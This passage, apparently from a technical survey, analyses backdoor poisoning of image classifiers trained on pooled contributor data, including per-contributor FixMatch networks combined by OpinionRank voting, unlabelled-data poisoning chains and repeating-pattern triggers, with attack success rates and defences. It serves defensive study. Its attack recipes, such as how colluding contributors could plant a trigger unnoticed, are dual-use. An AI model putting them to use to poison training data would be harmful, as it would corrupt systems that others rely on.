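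| Defence | CIFAR-10, one attack | CIFAR-10, seven together | Traffic signs, one attack | Traffic signs, six together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% | 89.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.6% | 81.1% | 9.7% | 89.2% |
| Activation clustering | 66.3% | 83.2% | 59.5% | 88.8% |
| Spectral signatures | 21.7% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 80.8% |
| BaDLoss | 4.0% | 8.0% | 32.7% | 10.3% |

Neural Cleanse went from being the best defence on traffic signs to being no help. Alex and colleagues explain that it looks for a class that differs from the median, and if attackers target enough classes, the median itself changes. This explanation is convincing for CIFAR-10, where seven of the ten classes were targets, but less so for the traffic signs, where only six of the 43 were. SCR also compares classes with their median, and its designers limit their claims to attacks with a single target label.

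Attackers can help each other without meaning to. A single-pixel trigger on traffic signs worked 1% of the time alone and 93% of the time when the other attacks were present. Alex and colleagues suspect that another attacker's patch in the same corner had made the network sensitive to changes there.

The BaDLoss defence starts with 250 images known to be clean. It trains a network for 30 rounds and records each image's loss after every round. An ordinary image has a loss curve like those of the clean examples, but the network may learn a poisoned image unusually fast or slowly. BaDLoss measures how far each curve lies from the 50 most similar clean curves, deletes the 40% of images with the largest distances and retrains.

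BaDLoss was by far the best defence in the combined tests, but it also deleted many clean images. At most a tenth of the images were poisoned, so at least three quarters of those it deleted were clean. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 88.43%. Spectral signatures deleted only 15% of the data in the same tests, so some of BaDLoss's advantage may come from deleting more. Alex and colleagues also warn that rare classes could be affected most, because their loss curves are less stable.

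### Triggers and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no detector can work without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without changing the labels. The trained network was then more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to another picture. But a real dataset might also contain correctly labelled pictures of cats in hats. They also found that adding a tennis ball to an unrelated photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", even though nobody planted that trigger.

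An ordinary object, such as a tennis ball, can meet the usual definition of a trigger, so someone who sees only the pooled data cannot say in general which patterns an attacker added and which occur naturally. Each defence therefore relies on an assumption about the attack. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned images form a separate group in the network's features, and Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to design an attack that violates it.

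Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. For them, a feature is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as having a yellow square. Let g(k) be the average performance, on images with that property, of networks whose training data contains exactly k other such images. The feature's strength at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the improvement from one more example. A successful trigger must be fairly strong, since a small number of poisoned images has to teach it. And if some natural feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better backdoor than the planted one, so a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one.

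A company might disagree, because it would still want to remove a yellow square planted by an attacker even if tennis balls were a bigger problem. Also, if there are several attackers, only one trigger can be the strongest. Alex and colleagues object that networks learn some backdoors more slowly than ordinary images, although learning speed is not quite the same as strength in this definition.

### What a tag can add

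A yellow square and a tennis ball both predict a label, but they got into the data in different ways, and a contributor tag records part of that history. A natural association between a pattern and a label should appear in pictures from many contributors, while one planted by contributor E appears only in E's pictures.

An attacker can't easily avoid exposure by choosing a common pattern. If contributor E puts graffiti on 15 signs and labels them "80 km/h", the other contributors' photographs of graffiti on stop signs and warning signs weaken the false link between graffiti and that label. A backdoor is easiest to plant with a pattern that appears only in the attacker's images, which is the kind of pattern a contributor tag exposes.

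But an honest contributor can have a unique pattern too. Suppose D's camera has a scratched lens that leaves a mark on all 2,250 of D's pictures and on no one else's. The labels help distinguish this mark from E's yellow square, which does predict the label. D photographed every kind of sign equally often, so only 4% of the marked images are labelled "80 km/h" and the mark doesn't predict any label.

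Suppose D took all its pictures on one stretch of road where every sign says 80. The scratch then predicts the label perfectly and appears in no one else's images. D's contribution looks just like one from an attacker who adds a faint mark to correctly labelled signs, and the tag can't distinguish the two. Blind detectors also have trouble with this case. According to the SCR paper, honest variation can also produce a shared shift, and D's scratch could do so unless the reference set included pictures from that camera.

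Even if D meant no harm, a network trained on these pictures may learn that the scratch means "80 km/h", and anyone who discovered this could use the scratch as a trigger. The company therefore has good reason to keep the network from learning that rule. If it uses a training method that limits what a single contributor can teach the model, it does not have to accuse D or even find the scratch.

With the tag, a defence can therefore make the kind of assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues say every defence needs, namely that real features of traffic signs should appear in more than one contributor's pictures. This can be false. If only D has photographed a rare mountain-road sign, the company would lose a real sign along with the scratch. Khaddaj and colleagues raise a similar problem for defences that trust only common features, since many useful features appear in just a few examples. But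 the company can help make this assumption hold before training starts by getting pictures of every kind of sign from at least two contributors, provided that the two tags belong to different people.

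## A separate model for each contributor, with the others' labels withheld

Dawson and colleagues train one classifier for each contributor, so the sign company trains five. A's classifier trains on A's 2,250 images with their labels and on the other 7,750 images without labels. The other four train the same way, each using only its own contributor's labels. All five then classify each new image, and the company combines their answers into one.

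Let Xⱼ be contributor j's images and Yⱼ the labels that came with them. Network j trains on

- labelled data: (Xⱼ, Yⱼ)
- unlabelled data: every X_ℓ with ℓ ≠ j.

Each of the five networks therefore trains on all the images but only one contributor's labels, so E's false labels can corrupt only E's network. The company doesn't have to identify the attacker or the trigger, and it doesn't discard any data.

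Training each network only on its own contributor's images would confine the false labels just as well, but A's network would then have only 90 examples of each kind of sign. The unlabelled images make up for much of that shortage, although they also put E's pictures in every network's training data.

### Training on images without labels

Semi-supervised learning means training on labelled examples together with others whose labels are absent or withheld. For photographs, Dawson and colleagues used an existing semi-supervised method, *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020), which combines two older ideas. The first is to train the network on labels it has assigned to images itself, called pseudo-labels. The second is to require that the network give the same answer when an image is distorted.

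An unlabelled image u goes through three steps:

1. The program makes a mildly altered copy α(u), shifted by up to an eighth of its width or height and mirrored half of the time. The network classifies the copy and returns a list of probabilities q.
2. If the highest probability in q is at least τ = 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label q̂. Otherwise the program skips the image for now.
3. The program makes a heavily distorted copy A(u), with randomly chosen changes and a patch blanked out, and trains the network to answer q̂ for that copy.

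The whole loss for one training step is

(1/B) Σ H(p_b, p(α(x_b))) + λ · (1/μB) Σ 1[max q_b ≥ τ] · H(q̂_b, p(A(u_b))).

The first sum covers B labelled images x_b with labels p_b. The second covers μB unlabelled images, and 1[…] is 1 if the image passes the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. H is the loss described earlier, −log of the probability the network gives the required class. Sohn and colleagues used 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images in each step and set λ to 1.

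Early in training the network's confidence rarely reaches 95%, so it learns almost entirely from the true labels. As it improves, it learns from more of the unlabelled images. With a low threshold, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by more than 1.5 percentage points. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavily distorted copy with a mildly altered one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%.

The complete method needs very few labels. On CIFAR-10 it reached 94.93% accuracy with 250 labelled images and about 95.7% with 4,000, treating the rest of the 50,000 training images as unlabelled. A contributor who supplies a fairly small share of the data can therefore still have a good network. The sign company would have to omit the mirroring, as Sohn and colleagues did for photographs of house numbers, because mirroring turns a "keep left" sign into a "keep right" sign.

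### Why the trigger loses its label

E's picture of a stop sign with a yellow square is labelled "80 km/h" in the merged pool, but A's network never receives that label. The square covers only a small part of the sign, and the network has learned from A's own pictures what stop signs look like, so it will probably classify the picture as "stop" with high confidence. It then trains on a distorted copy of the picture with "stop" as the pseudo-label.

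If the same happens with all of E's pictures, A's network trains on 1,000 images with yellow squares, of which only 40 have the pseudo-label "80 km/h". That is 4%, the same share as among images without squares, so the square no longer helps predict the label. E's images may even help, since they train the network to ignore the pattern that E wants to exploit.

This defence works only if the pseudo-labels differ from the label E wants. If E puts its squares only on genuine 80 km/h signs, the correct pseudo-label is also the target label, and the square again appears with only one class. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) and *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) describe effective backdoor attacks on semi-supervised training, so withholding labels does not fully protect a model.

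The design should, however, work well against an annotator who changes only labels. The images are clean, and the false labels reach only one network if the tags record who labelled each image.

E's own network has only 1,000 labelled images, all labelled "80 km/h", so it can fit them perfectly by predicting "80 km/h" for every image. The unlabelled images don't correct this, because the network generates their pseudo-labels itself and will soon label them "80 km/h" too. It probably ends up making that prediction whether or not an image contains a yellow square.

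### Combining the answers

The company now has five answers for each picture and doesn't know which network to distrust. Researchers in learning from crowds have long studied the same problem with human annotators instead of networks.

The oldest result is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters are independent and each has the same probability, above 0.5, of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right. For example, five voters who are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority 94% of the time. With k possible answers, the average voter only has to be right with probability above 1/k. The theorem does not apply when attackers collude, because their votes are not independent.

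Later methods estimate how good each annotator is. Dawid and Skene's method gives every annotator a table of how often they mistake each class for each other class. It guesses the true labels, estimates the tables from that guess, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats. GLAD, a later model, also allows for difficult images. In GLAD, annotator j labels image i correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−αⱼβᵢ)),

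where αⱼ is the annotator's skill and βᵢ is high for easy images. A negative αⱼ describes someone who is wrong more often than right.

Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *OpinionRank*, proposed a method with no such model of how people make mistakes, and Dawson and colleagues use it to combine their networks. It relies only on how often the voters agree, and runs separately for each class:

1. For the class "stop", say, turn each network's answers into yes or no.
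2. For each pair of networks i and j, compute aᵢⱼ, the share of images on which they agree.
3. Turn each network's row of agreements into probabilities, Cᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aᵢₖ).
4. Find the weights v that satisfy vⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢCᵢⱼ and add up to 1.
5. Give the class a score for each image, the total weight of the networks that answered yes.

The method predicts the class with the highest score. The weights in step 4 describe a random walk that starts at any network and repeatedly moves to another, chosen with the probabilities in the current network's row. In the long run, vⱼ is the share of time the walk spends at network j. Google's original PageRank method ranked web pages in much the same way, using the links between pages to set the probabilities.

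The method is not far from a plain vote. Every agreement lies between 0 and 1, so the entries in a row of C can differ by at most a factor of e, about 2.7, and no network can have more than e times the weight of another. The differences are usually much smaller. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, four honest networks that always agree and one attacker's network that always gives the target label. An equal vote would give each network a weight of 0.20. By the formulas above, the attacker's network gets 0.13 for the target class and 0.19 for any other class.

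One of Dawson and Polikar's simulations fits this. In it, 50 annotators labelled 1,000 images, and all of them labelled the easy half correctly. When each annotator was right only 54% of the time on the hard half, OpinionRank mislabelled 14% of the images. By the binomial formula, a simple majority vote would also mislabel about 14%. In another version, nearly all of the annotators were 95% accurate, and Dawson and Polikar report 0.0% errors for OpinionRank and 11.2% for majority voting. But they took the 11.2% from an earlier paper, and the two figures can't describe the same conditions, because a majority of such accurate annotators would almost never be wrong.

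The method did better with human annotators. When 53 annotators judged which of 240 photographs showed ducks, OpinionRank got 86.7% right, majority voting 68.3% and GLAD 60.4%. None of these tests involved a group of annotators who had agreed to give the same false labels.

### An earlier version for false labels

Crowd methods normally need several people to label the same picture, which multiplies the cost of labelling, and the sign company has only one label per picture. A year before the backdoor paper, Dawson and Polikar (2021) found a way round this requirement in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*. If a network can imitate each labeller, the company can use it to predict how that labeller would have labelled everyone else's pictures.

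Their study covered what they call labeller-dependent noise, in which each labeller makes errors of their own kind, and did not include triggers. Labeller j has an internal classifier f_θⱼ, and an honest labeller gives the class it ranks as most likely for an image. A malicious labeller gives the second most likely class, intended as a false label that is easy to confuse with the true one. If the malicious labeller's best guess is wrong, the label they give may be correct by accident.

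The defence has three stages. First, the company trains one semi-supervised network per labeller, as in the backdoor paper. Second, it has each network label the training images that its labeller didn't, so that every image has a real or imitated label from every labeller, and merges each image's labels with OpinionRank. Third, it trains a final classifier on the merged labels with DivideMix, a method designed for data with wrong labels. The second stage is meant to remove the malicious labels, and the third to reduce the honest mistakes that remain.

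Dawson and Polikar simulated the labellers with networks trained on small samples. On handwritten digits there were ten labellers, and the honest ones made about 7.6% errors. On photographed house numbers there were five, with about 9% errors. They tried two attacks:

| Attack | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Data flooding: one attacker supplies more and more labels | 9 honest labellers with 1,000 labels each; attacker with up to 49,000 | 4 honest labellers with 20,000 labels each; attacker with up to 424,000 |
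| Multiple adversaries: more and more labellers are malicious | 10 labellers with 5,800 labels each; up to 9 malicious | 5 labellers with 100,000 labels each; up to 4 malicious |

In the largest flooding attacks, the attacker supplied about 84% of all labels. DivideMix on its own and two other methods for noisy labels failed as the attacker's share of the labels grew. The three-stage method stayed accurate because the attacker had only one vote in ten or one in five, and the honest labellers' networks could still learn from the attacker's pictures. Without the third stage, the method also withstood the attacker but kept more of the honest labellers' mistakes.

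The three-stage method tolerated more malicious labellers than competing methods did, but it also failed when there were many. Dawson and Polikar list this as a limitation and point out that every method of learning from crowds has it.

The backdoor paper omits the third stage in its experiments and combines the networks directly on the test images. The company would then have to run five networks on every picture instead of one. Distilling the merged labels into a single classifier would take less computation to run, but the 2021 experiments didn't test whether that classifier would resist triggers.

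### Results against backdoors

Dawson and colleagues tested the design on the three poisoned datasets on which the pooled network had failed, each divided at random among five contributors. They also ran versions with two or three attackers. Each attacker supplied 10% of the training images, adding their own pattern to all of them and relabelling them as their own target class. The honest contributors supplied equal shares of the rest. The pattern was in a corner of the digit and CIFAR-10 images, but at a random place on the traffic signs, like a sticker.

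The baseline is an ordinary network trained on the merged data. The table gives accuracy on test images with a trigger, averaged over five runs. The columns for three attackers show the lowest and highest accuracy across their three triggers.

| Dataset | Pooled, one attacker | Separate networks, one attacker | Pooled, three attackers | Separate networks, three attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 9.81% | 97.14% | 9.8–10.2% | 93.9–95.7% |
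| CIFAR-10 | 12.29% | 93.41% | 6.5–11.5% | 92.5–92.6% |
| German traffic signs | 0.48% | 97.59% | 0.7–5.2% | 96.9–97.0% |

The pooled network's remaining accuracy is roughly the target class's share of the test set. The first attacker's target class makes up 9.8% of the digit test set (980 zeros among 10,000 images) but only 0.48% of the traffic-sign test set (60 20-km/h speed-limit signs among 12,630 images). So the attack worked about equally well on both datasets, although an accuracy of 0.48% looks much worse than 9.81%.

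These accuracies also limit how high the defended system's attack success rate could be. On CIFAR-10 with one attacker, the system misclassified 6.59% of the triggered images. If it had given the target label in all of those cases, the attack success rate would be 7.3%. The true rate is probably far lower, because the system also misclassified 6.60% of clean images, so the trigger evidently added no errors.

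Performance varied more on the digits. With three attackers, clean accuracy averaged 95.1%, with a confidence interval of ±5.8 points. Four runs at about 97% and one at about 87% would produce such an interval. The pooled network scored 99.1% on the same clean images, so the defence lowered average accuracy by 4 points.

### What the tags contributed

On CIFAR-10 with one attacker, clean accuracy rose from 87.28% for the pooled network to 93.40% for the defended system. The two also differed in architecture and training method, so the gain should not be credited to the tags. The pooled network was a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on labels in the usual way for 30 epochs, while the defended system consisted of five Wide ResNet-28 networks trained with FixMatch. Each honest contributor had 11,250 labelled images, and Sohn and colleagues had already exceeded 95% with 4,000 labels, without dividing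 the data among contributors.

A different type of network is unlikely to explain the protection against triggers, a rise from 12% to 93% on triggered images, because networks of many types learn such patches easily. A better control would have been to shuffle the tags, so that the images fell into five random groups, and then train and combine the networks exactly as before. This would have been simple, but Dawson and colleagues don't report doing it. About a tenth of the images in each group would have been poisoned, and all five networks would probably have learned the backdoor. If they did, the difference could be attributed to the tags.

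They also do not compare their design with any other defence. Some of the obvious alternatives withhold labels too, but do not use contributor tags. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) describes two, DBD and ASD. DBD first trains the network's feature extractor on images without their labels, and ASD starts from a weak but clean model and improves it by semi-supervised learning. If either stopped the same attacks, a company would not need the tags, at least against attackers this conspicuous.

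There also seems to be no independent replication. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the paper by Dawson and colleagues as a 2022 preprint. Dawson and Polikar's earlier paper on false labels is also a preprint, marked "submitted for publication" in the repository of Rowan University, where the work began. OpinionRank, however, appeared at a conference in 2021.

### Contributors who differ

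Dividing a dataset at random gives every honest contributor images of every class, in about the same proportions and photographed in the same ways. Real contributors are seldom so alike, and their differences weaken the design in several ways.

Pseudo-labels get worse first. A's network learns what a stop sign looks like from A's pictures, so if A photographs only by day, the network may make low-confidence predictions on D's pictures taken at night. The choice of labelled images can matter a lot. In an extreme test by Sohn and colleagues, with one labelled image per class on CIFAR-10, typical examples led to a median accuracy of 78%, while unusual ones led to 10%, which is no better than guessing. A contributor with thousands of labels is in a much better position, but one who sends in 20 unusual photographs might not be.

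A contributor who supplies only one class has the same problem as E. Its network is trained on a single label and probably assigns it to every image. If every contributor supplied a single class, as the attacker did in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, every network would vote for its own class and the combined answer would be worthless, even without an attacker.

Rare classes, such as the mountain-road sign that only D has photographed, are a milder version of this. The other four networks have never seen the sign's label, so they can't output it, and if they classify the sign as some similar one, they outvote D's network. Even if two contributors had photographed the sign, the other three networks could still outvote theirs by agreeing on a wrong label.

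The number of contributors also limits the method, because the company has to train a network for each one on the full set of images. Dawson and Polikar acknowledge the computation this requires and note that the networks can train in parallel. Training is manageable with five contributors, but not for a web collection with a separate network for every domain. The voting itself is fast. OpinionRank took less than 18 seconds for a million yes-or-no questions put to 100 voters.

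### An attacker who poisons less

In the experiments, the attackers' networks were probably almost useless, because their labelled data held only one class. The voting scheme therefore had to overrule networks that were wrong on nearly every picture, which is easier than overruling a network that is wrong only when the backdoor trigger is present.

E's 1,000 images include 15 that are patched and mislabelled. E's network learns all 25 kinds of sign from the 985 clean images. It probably also learns the yellow square, since the 15 images make up 1.5% of its labelled data, although nobody has tested this with FixMatch. On ordinary signs, its predictions match those of the networks for A, B, C and D, and OpinionRank gives it the same weight as each of the others.

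The way Dawson and colleagues tested their system could hide this problem. OpinionRank computes its weights from a batch of images, and they put the trigger on every image in the triggered test set. If they computed the weights on that set alone, as they appear to have done, even a carefully backdoored network would stand out, because it would give every image the target label. On the road, perhaps one image in many thousands would contain the trigger, a yellow square, and comparing the networks' answers would not expose the backdoored one.

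Still, a single contributor gains little from careful poisoning against this design, because E has only one vote. Four honest networks that recognise the stop sign will outvote it whatever its weight. E can change the result only where they disagree, for instance on a faded sign that two of them classify as 60 and two as 80.

### Attackers who work together

With several attackers, the result depends on whether they share a goal. The table shows plain vote counts for a stop sign with a yellow square, assuming that every honest network classifies it as "stop". These counts are calculated, not experimental.

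| Attackers among the five contributors | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 "stop", 1 "80 km/h" | stop |
| Three with different triggers and targets, all data poisoned | 2 "stop", 1 each for three other signs | stop |
| Three with different triggers and targets, few images poisoned | 4 "stop", 1 "80 km/h" | stop |
| Two colluding | 3 "stop", 2 "80 km/h" | stop |
| Three colluding | 2 "stop", 3 "80 km/h" | 80 km/h |

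The second row corresponds to the experiments with three attackers, where two honest networks were enough because the attackers' networks split their votes. If the two honest networks disagreed, there would be five different answers with one vote each, and OpinionRank's weights would break the tie. With ten equally common classes, an attacker's network that always gives its own target has a weight of about 0.13 for that class, against about 0.20 for an honest network's answer, so one of the honest networks wins. That may be why the system's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than a point when the number of attackers rose from two to three.

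In the third row, the other two attackers actually help the company, because their networks have not learned to respond to E's yellow square and so classify the stop sign correctly. The experiments were therefore a harder test of the defence than three careful attackers acting separately, but an easier one than three acting together.

Two colluders lose only if the three honest networks agree. If one of those assigns the sign to a third class, the plain vote is tied at two each. Three colluders win, and the weights don't help, because networks that agree raise each other's weights. The amount of data doesn't matter either. With the proportions in the experiments, three attackers who supply 30% of the images outvote two honest contributors who supply 70%. Vote counts like these can also be used to derive a certificate, a proof of how many contributors an attacker would need, but Dawson and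 colleagues do not offer one.

Whether the company notices the attack depends on how much data the colluders poison. If they patch and relabel all their images, their three networks classify every picture as "80 km/h", including clean ones. The system's accuracy on clean signs falls to about 4%, so the company would not deploy it. If each colluder poisons only 15 images, all five networks classify clean signs well and the system passes its tests. It then classifies a stop sign with a yellow square on it as "80 km/h" by three votes to two. This attack would take 45 poisoned images out of 10,000, provided that 15 are enough for each network to learn the trigger. A set of trusted clean test images would not help the company decide which networks to trust, because all five agree on those images.

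## Poisoned images in the shared unlabelled data

Three colluding contributors can outvote two honest ones. A single contributor, such as E, might control the vote alone, because the design withholds only E's labels from the other networks. All five networks still train on E's images.

Dawson and colleagues argue that a trigger without its false label is only noise. Independent evidence supports this in the case they tested. In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr put triggers on unlabelled images from classes other than the target. These attacks failed completely because the trigger was paired with many different pseudo-labels. But an attacker can also choose images that will get the pseudo-label the attack needs.

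### How a wrong pseudo-label spreads

Networks usually classify similar images similarly, so training on one image's pseudo-label also raises the network's confidence on images that resemble it. Once that confidence passes the threshold, those images receive pseudo-labels too, and labels spread step by step from the labelled images to the rest. This process never checks pseudo-labels against the true labels, so it also reinforces and spreads wrong ones that pass the threshold.

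*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) showed that an attacker can direct this process. The attack aims to get one particular picture misclassified and uses no trigger, so it is not a backdoor. To get a certain stop sign classified as "80 km/h", for example, the attacker starts from a correctly labelled 80 km/h sign and adds unlabelled images that change gradually from that sign into the stop sign. Each image is close enough to the one before it for the label to pass along the chain. A single poisoned image near the boundary between the classes doesn't work, since the network gives it the correct pseudo-label. In one run, the network recognised the labelled end of the chain after about ten passes through the data and began to misclassify the target picture at pass 80.

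The table shows how many of eight attempts succeeded when the attacker poisoned 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and how many succeeded at 0.5%. UDA and MixMatch are other methods that train on guessed labels. STL-10 is a photograph collection made for semi-supervised learning.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 7, then 8 | 7, then 8 | 6, then 8 |
| UDA | 5, then 8 | 5, then 6 | not tested |
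| MixMatch | 5, then 8 | 4, then 5 | 4, then 7 |

Overall, 67% of the attacks succeeded at the lower share, which is about 50 images for CIFAR-10, and 91% at the higher one. With only eight attempts per cell, small differences between methods mean little. But FixMatch, which Dawson and colleagues used for photographs, was at least as easy to attack as the others in every comparison. Carlini found that older, less accurate methods were much harder to poison, and that newer methods became harder to poison when he deliberately trained them less well. He suspects that better methods are more vulnerable because they learn more from the unlabelled data.

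Contributors in the sign example have far more labels than the 40 that Carlini used for CIFAR-10 and house numbers. More labels helped some methods resist attacks. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, only one of eight attacks on MixMatch succeeded, but seven of eight still succeeded on FixMatch.

Separate networks do make things harder for this attacker. In the main experiments, the attacker knew at least one of the victim's labelled images and started the chain there. In the sign example, each picture is labelled in only one network, so a chain that starts from one of E's signs starts from an unlabelled picture in the other four. Carlini's version for an attacker who knows none of the training data is a closer comparison. With 1% of the data poisoned, it produced the intended label on FixMatch in four of eight attempts on CIFAR-10 and five of eight on house numbers, though the target picture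 got some wrong label every time.

### Watching which images learn together

Chains of simple blends are easy to find because three or more of the images lie on a straight line in pixel space. But Carlini also made chains with a generative model, which produces more natural intermediate images, and nine of ten attacks using these chains succeeded. He therefore proposed a defence based on how predictions change during training.

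Let f_k(u) be the network's list of probabilities for unlabelled image u after pass k, and let d_k(u) = f_{k+1}(u) − f_k(u) be the change during the next pass. For two images u and v, the defence computes, in essence,

D(u, v) = Σ_k ‖d_k(u) − d_{k+1}(v)‖².

A small D means that the prediction for v changes as the prediction for u did one pass earlier. The prediction for an ordinary image depends on many other images, so it doesn't closely track the prediction for any one of them. In a chain, each image's prediction mostly tracks those of its neighbours. The defence averages the five smallest values of D for each image, then removes the images with the lowest averages.

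In a typical run on CIFAR-10, clean images scored about 0.02 on average, and every poisoned image scored below 0.0002. The defence separated the two groups perfectly in every successful attack Carlini tested. When an attack failed, the defence still found all the poisoned images but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones.

The company would have to train each network twice, so five networks would take ten training runs. The clean images closest to rejection were near-duplicates of each other, so the defence could reject consecutive video frames from an honest contributor. Carlini expects later attacks to defeat the defence. He designed it for chains of images, and a backdoor attack can use ordinary pictures that the network learns to label from the rest of their class in the normal way.

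### Backdoors that use correct pseudo-labels

Shejwalkar and colleagues planted a backdoor without causing any wrong pseudo-labels. Their attacker adds a faint repeating pattern to pictures that belong to the target class and submits them without labels. The network learns the class from its clean labelled images, recognises the poisoned pictures and gives them the correct pseudo-label. It then trains on pictures that share a label and a pattern, and the pattern is easier to learn than the contents.

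A small patch on pictures of the target class reached only 10.1% attack success against FixMatch on CIFAR-10, because the heavy distortions in semi-supervised training often crop or cover it. A pattern repeated across the whole image survives these distortions, which may even help the attack. They make the picture harder to recognise after the network has already assigned its pseudo-label, and Turner and colleagues found that networks rely most on a trigger when the rest of the image is hard to recognise. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* likewise attributes success to the pseudo-labels that poisoned images receive and to how hard their class is to recognise.

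Most of the experiments poisoned 0.2% of the training data, or 100 images for CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the classes and the training method, but not the network's design or any of the labelled data. These are the attack success rates:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 88.1% | 91.8% | 97.1% | 92.4% |
| MixMatch | 96.8% | 92.8% | 83.7% | 86.2% |
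| ReMixMatch | 84.3% | 97.1% | 51.1% | 82.2% |
| UDA | 81.5% | not tested | 95.5% | 57.1% |
| FlexMatch | 87.9% | not tested | 50.1% | 49.8% |

The attack on UDA needed a poisoning rate of only 0.1% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed little, and FixMatch's was slightly higher on CIFAR-10 with the poison than without it.

The attack was most reliable when 0.2% to 0.4% of the data was poisoned. It weakened above that because some of the poisoned images then received arbitrary pseudo-labels. It also tended to be weaker when the network was bad at recognising the target class.

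Shejwalkar and colleagues then tried five existing defences. Against FixMatch on CIFAR-10, retraining the finished network on clean labelled images reduced attack success from 88.1% to 81.5%. Removing little-used parts of the network before retraining did no better. Neural attention distillation, which trains the network to imitate a retrained copy of itself, reduced attack success to 64.0% but lowered clean accuracy by five points. Anti-backdoor learning, which looks for images whose loss falls unusually fast, had no effect because the distortions kept the losses of poisoned and clean images nearly equal. STRIP, the test that blends incoming images, detected over 90% of house-number images containing the trigger with FixMatch and failed in the three other cases.

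### One contributor and five votes

To attack the sign company this way, E would add a faint pattern to some of its genuine 80 km/h signs. Poisoning 0.2% of the pool would take 20 pictures, which is half of E's 40 pictures of that sign and 2% of its whole contribution. Every label would be true, and E's label counts would still be even. The networks for A, B, C and D never receive E's labels, but they would probably recognise the 20 signs and train on them as "80 km/h". E's own network already has the labels. A stop sign with the pattern could then get five votes for "80 km/h", and OpinionRank would find no disagreement to act on.

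This is an inference from separate experiments. Dawson and colleagues tested only visible patches with false labels, while Shejwalkar and colleagues attacked single networks.

If each network followed the trigger with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of the five would follow it with probability

Σ_{k=3}^{5} C(5, k) pᵏ (1 − p)^(5−k),

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k networks out of five. With p = 0.88, the result is about 0.99, so voting would make the attack more reliable. This is Condorcet's theorem working for the attacker. With p = 0.3 the result is 0.16, so the vote would still help against a weak attack. In practice the networks share most of their images and would often fail on the same pictures, which would keep the combined rate closer to p.

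More labels are unlikely to prevent this. In *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), the same attack succeeded 93.8% of the time against FixMatch with 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10. The honest contributors in Dawson and colleagues' experiment had more labels, 11,250 each. But Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested an ordinary network trained with heavy distortions and labels on all the images, and the pattern still worked 88.9% of the time.

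It is less clear that 20 pictures would be enough. The experiments used at least 50, in larger datasets, and don't show whether success depends on the number of pictures or their share of the data. They also didn't include traffic signs.

Dawson and colleagues' more basic objection to triggers that cover the whole image is that an attacker cannot add a precise pattern to everything a camera sees. This is a good objection when the images come from a car's camera, but not when a service accepts uploaded files. Sign classifiers often receive only the part of the picture containing the sign, so a printed film over the sign might cover most of the input. But Shejwalkar and colleagues added their patterns digitally, and a printed one might well fail.

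Researchers could test this directly by dividing CIFAR-10 among five contributors as before, having one of them add the pattern to 100 correctly labelled images of a single class, and training the five FixMatch networks. They would measure attack success for each network and for the vote, then repeat the test without giving the attacker's images to the other four networks. If the honest networks responded to the trigger only in the first version, the shared images must have carried the backdoor. The test would take fairly little computing time. Shejwalkar and colleagues needed 28 hours to train one FixMatch network on an older graphics card, so five of similar size would take about six days.

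### Cleaning the images instead of the labels

Recent defences try to break the link between pattern and pseudo-label without using contributor tags. Wang and colleagues make three changes to training. They blur images to weaken fine patterns. Early in training, they teach the network which classes an unlabelled image does not belong to, since a single pattern is little help in ruling out every other class. Later, they mix unlabelled images with labelled ones from other classes, so that the pattern appears with many labels.

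The method reduced the average success rate of the tested attacks from 84.7% to 1.8%. For FixMatch on CIFAR-10, it reduced the repeating pattern's success rate from 93.8% to 2.5%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.2% to 93.4%. According to the paper's abstract, the method does not sacrifice clean accuracy, but on CIFAR-100 clean accuracy fell from 71.1% to 65.4%. Blurring alone reduced the attack's success rate to 8.9% on CIFAR-10. Learning what an image is not, without blurring, reduced it to 1.2% but lowered clean accuracy to 86.4%. This kind of learning might therefore still stop an attacker who used a smoother pattern to get past the blur.

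In *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-Supervised Learning*, Lee, Kao and colleagues (2025) defend against repeating patterns by adding small disturbances to a chosen band of frequencies in the unlabelled images. They report that this cut attack success from 99.78% to 0% without reducing accuracy or requiring extra clean labels.

The company could add either defence to all five networks without changing the voting. This looks like the most practical protection at present, although the results come from single networks and the company would again rely on assumptions about the trigger.

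Withholding every label does not prevent backdoor attacks. In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in networks that learn from unlabelled images, and their attacker had no labels either. DBD, the alternative that first trains a feature extractor without labels, may be vulnerable to such attacks.

### Restricting what crosses between contributors

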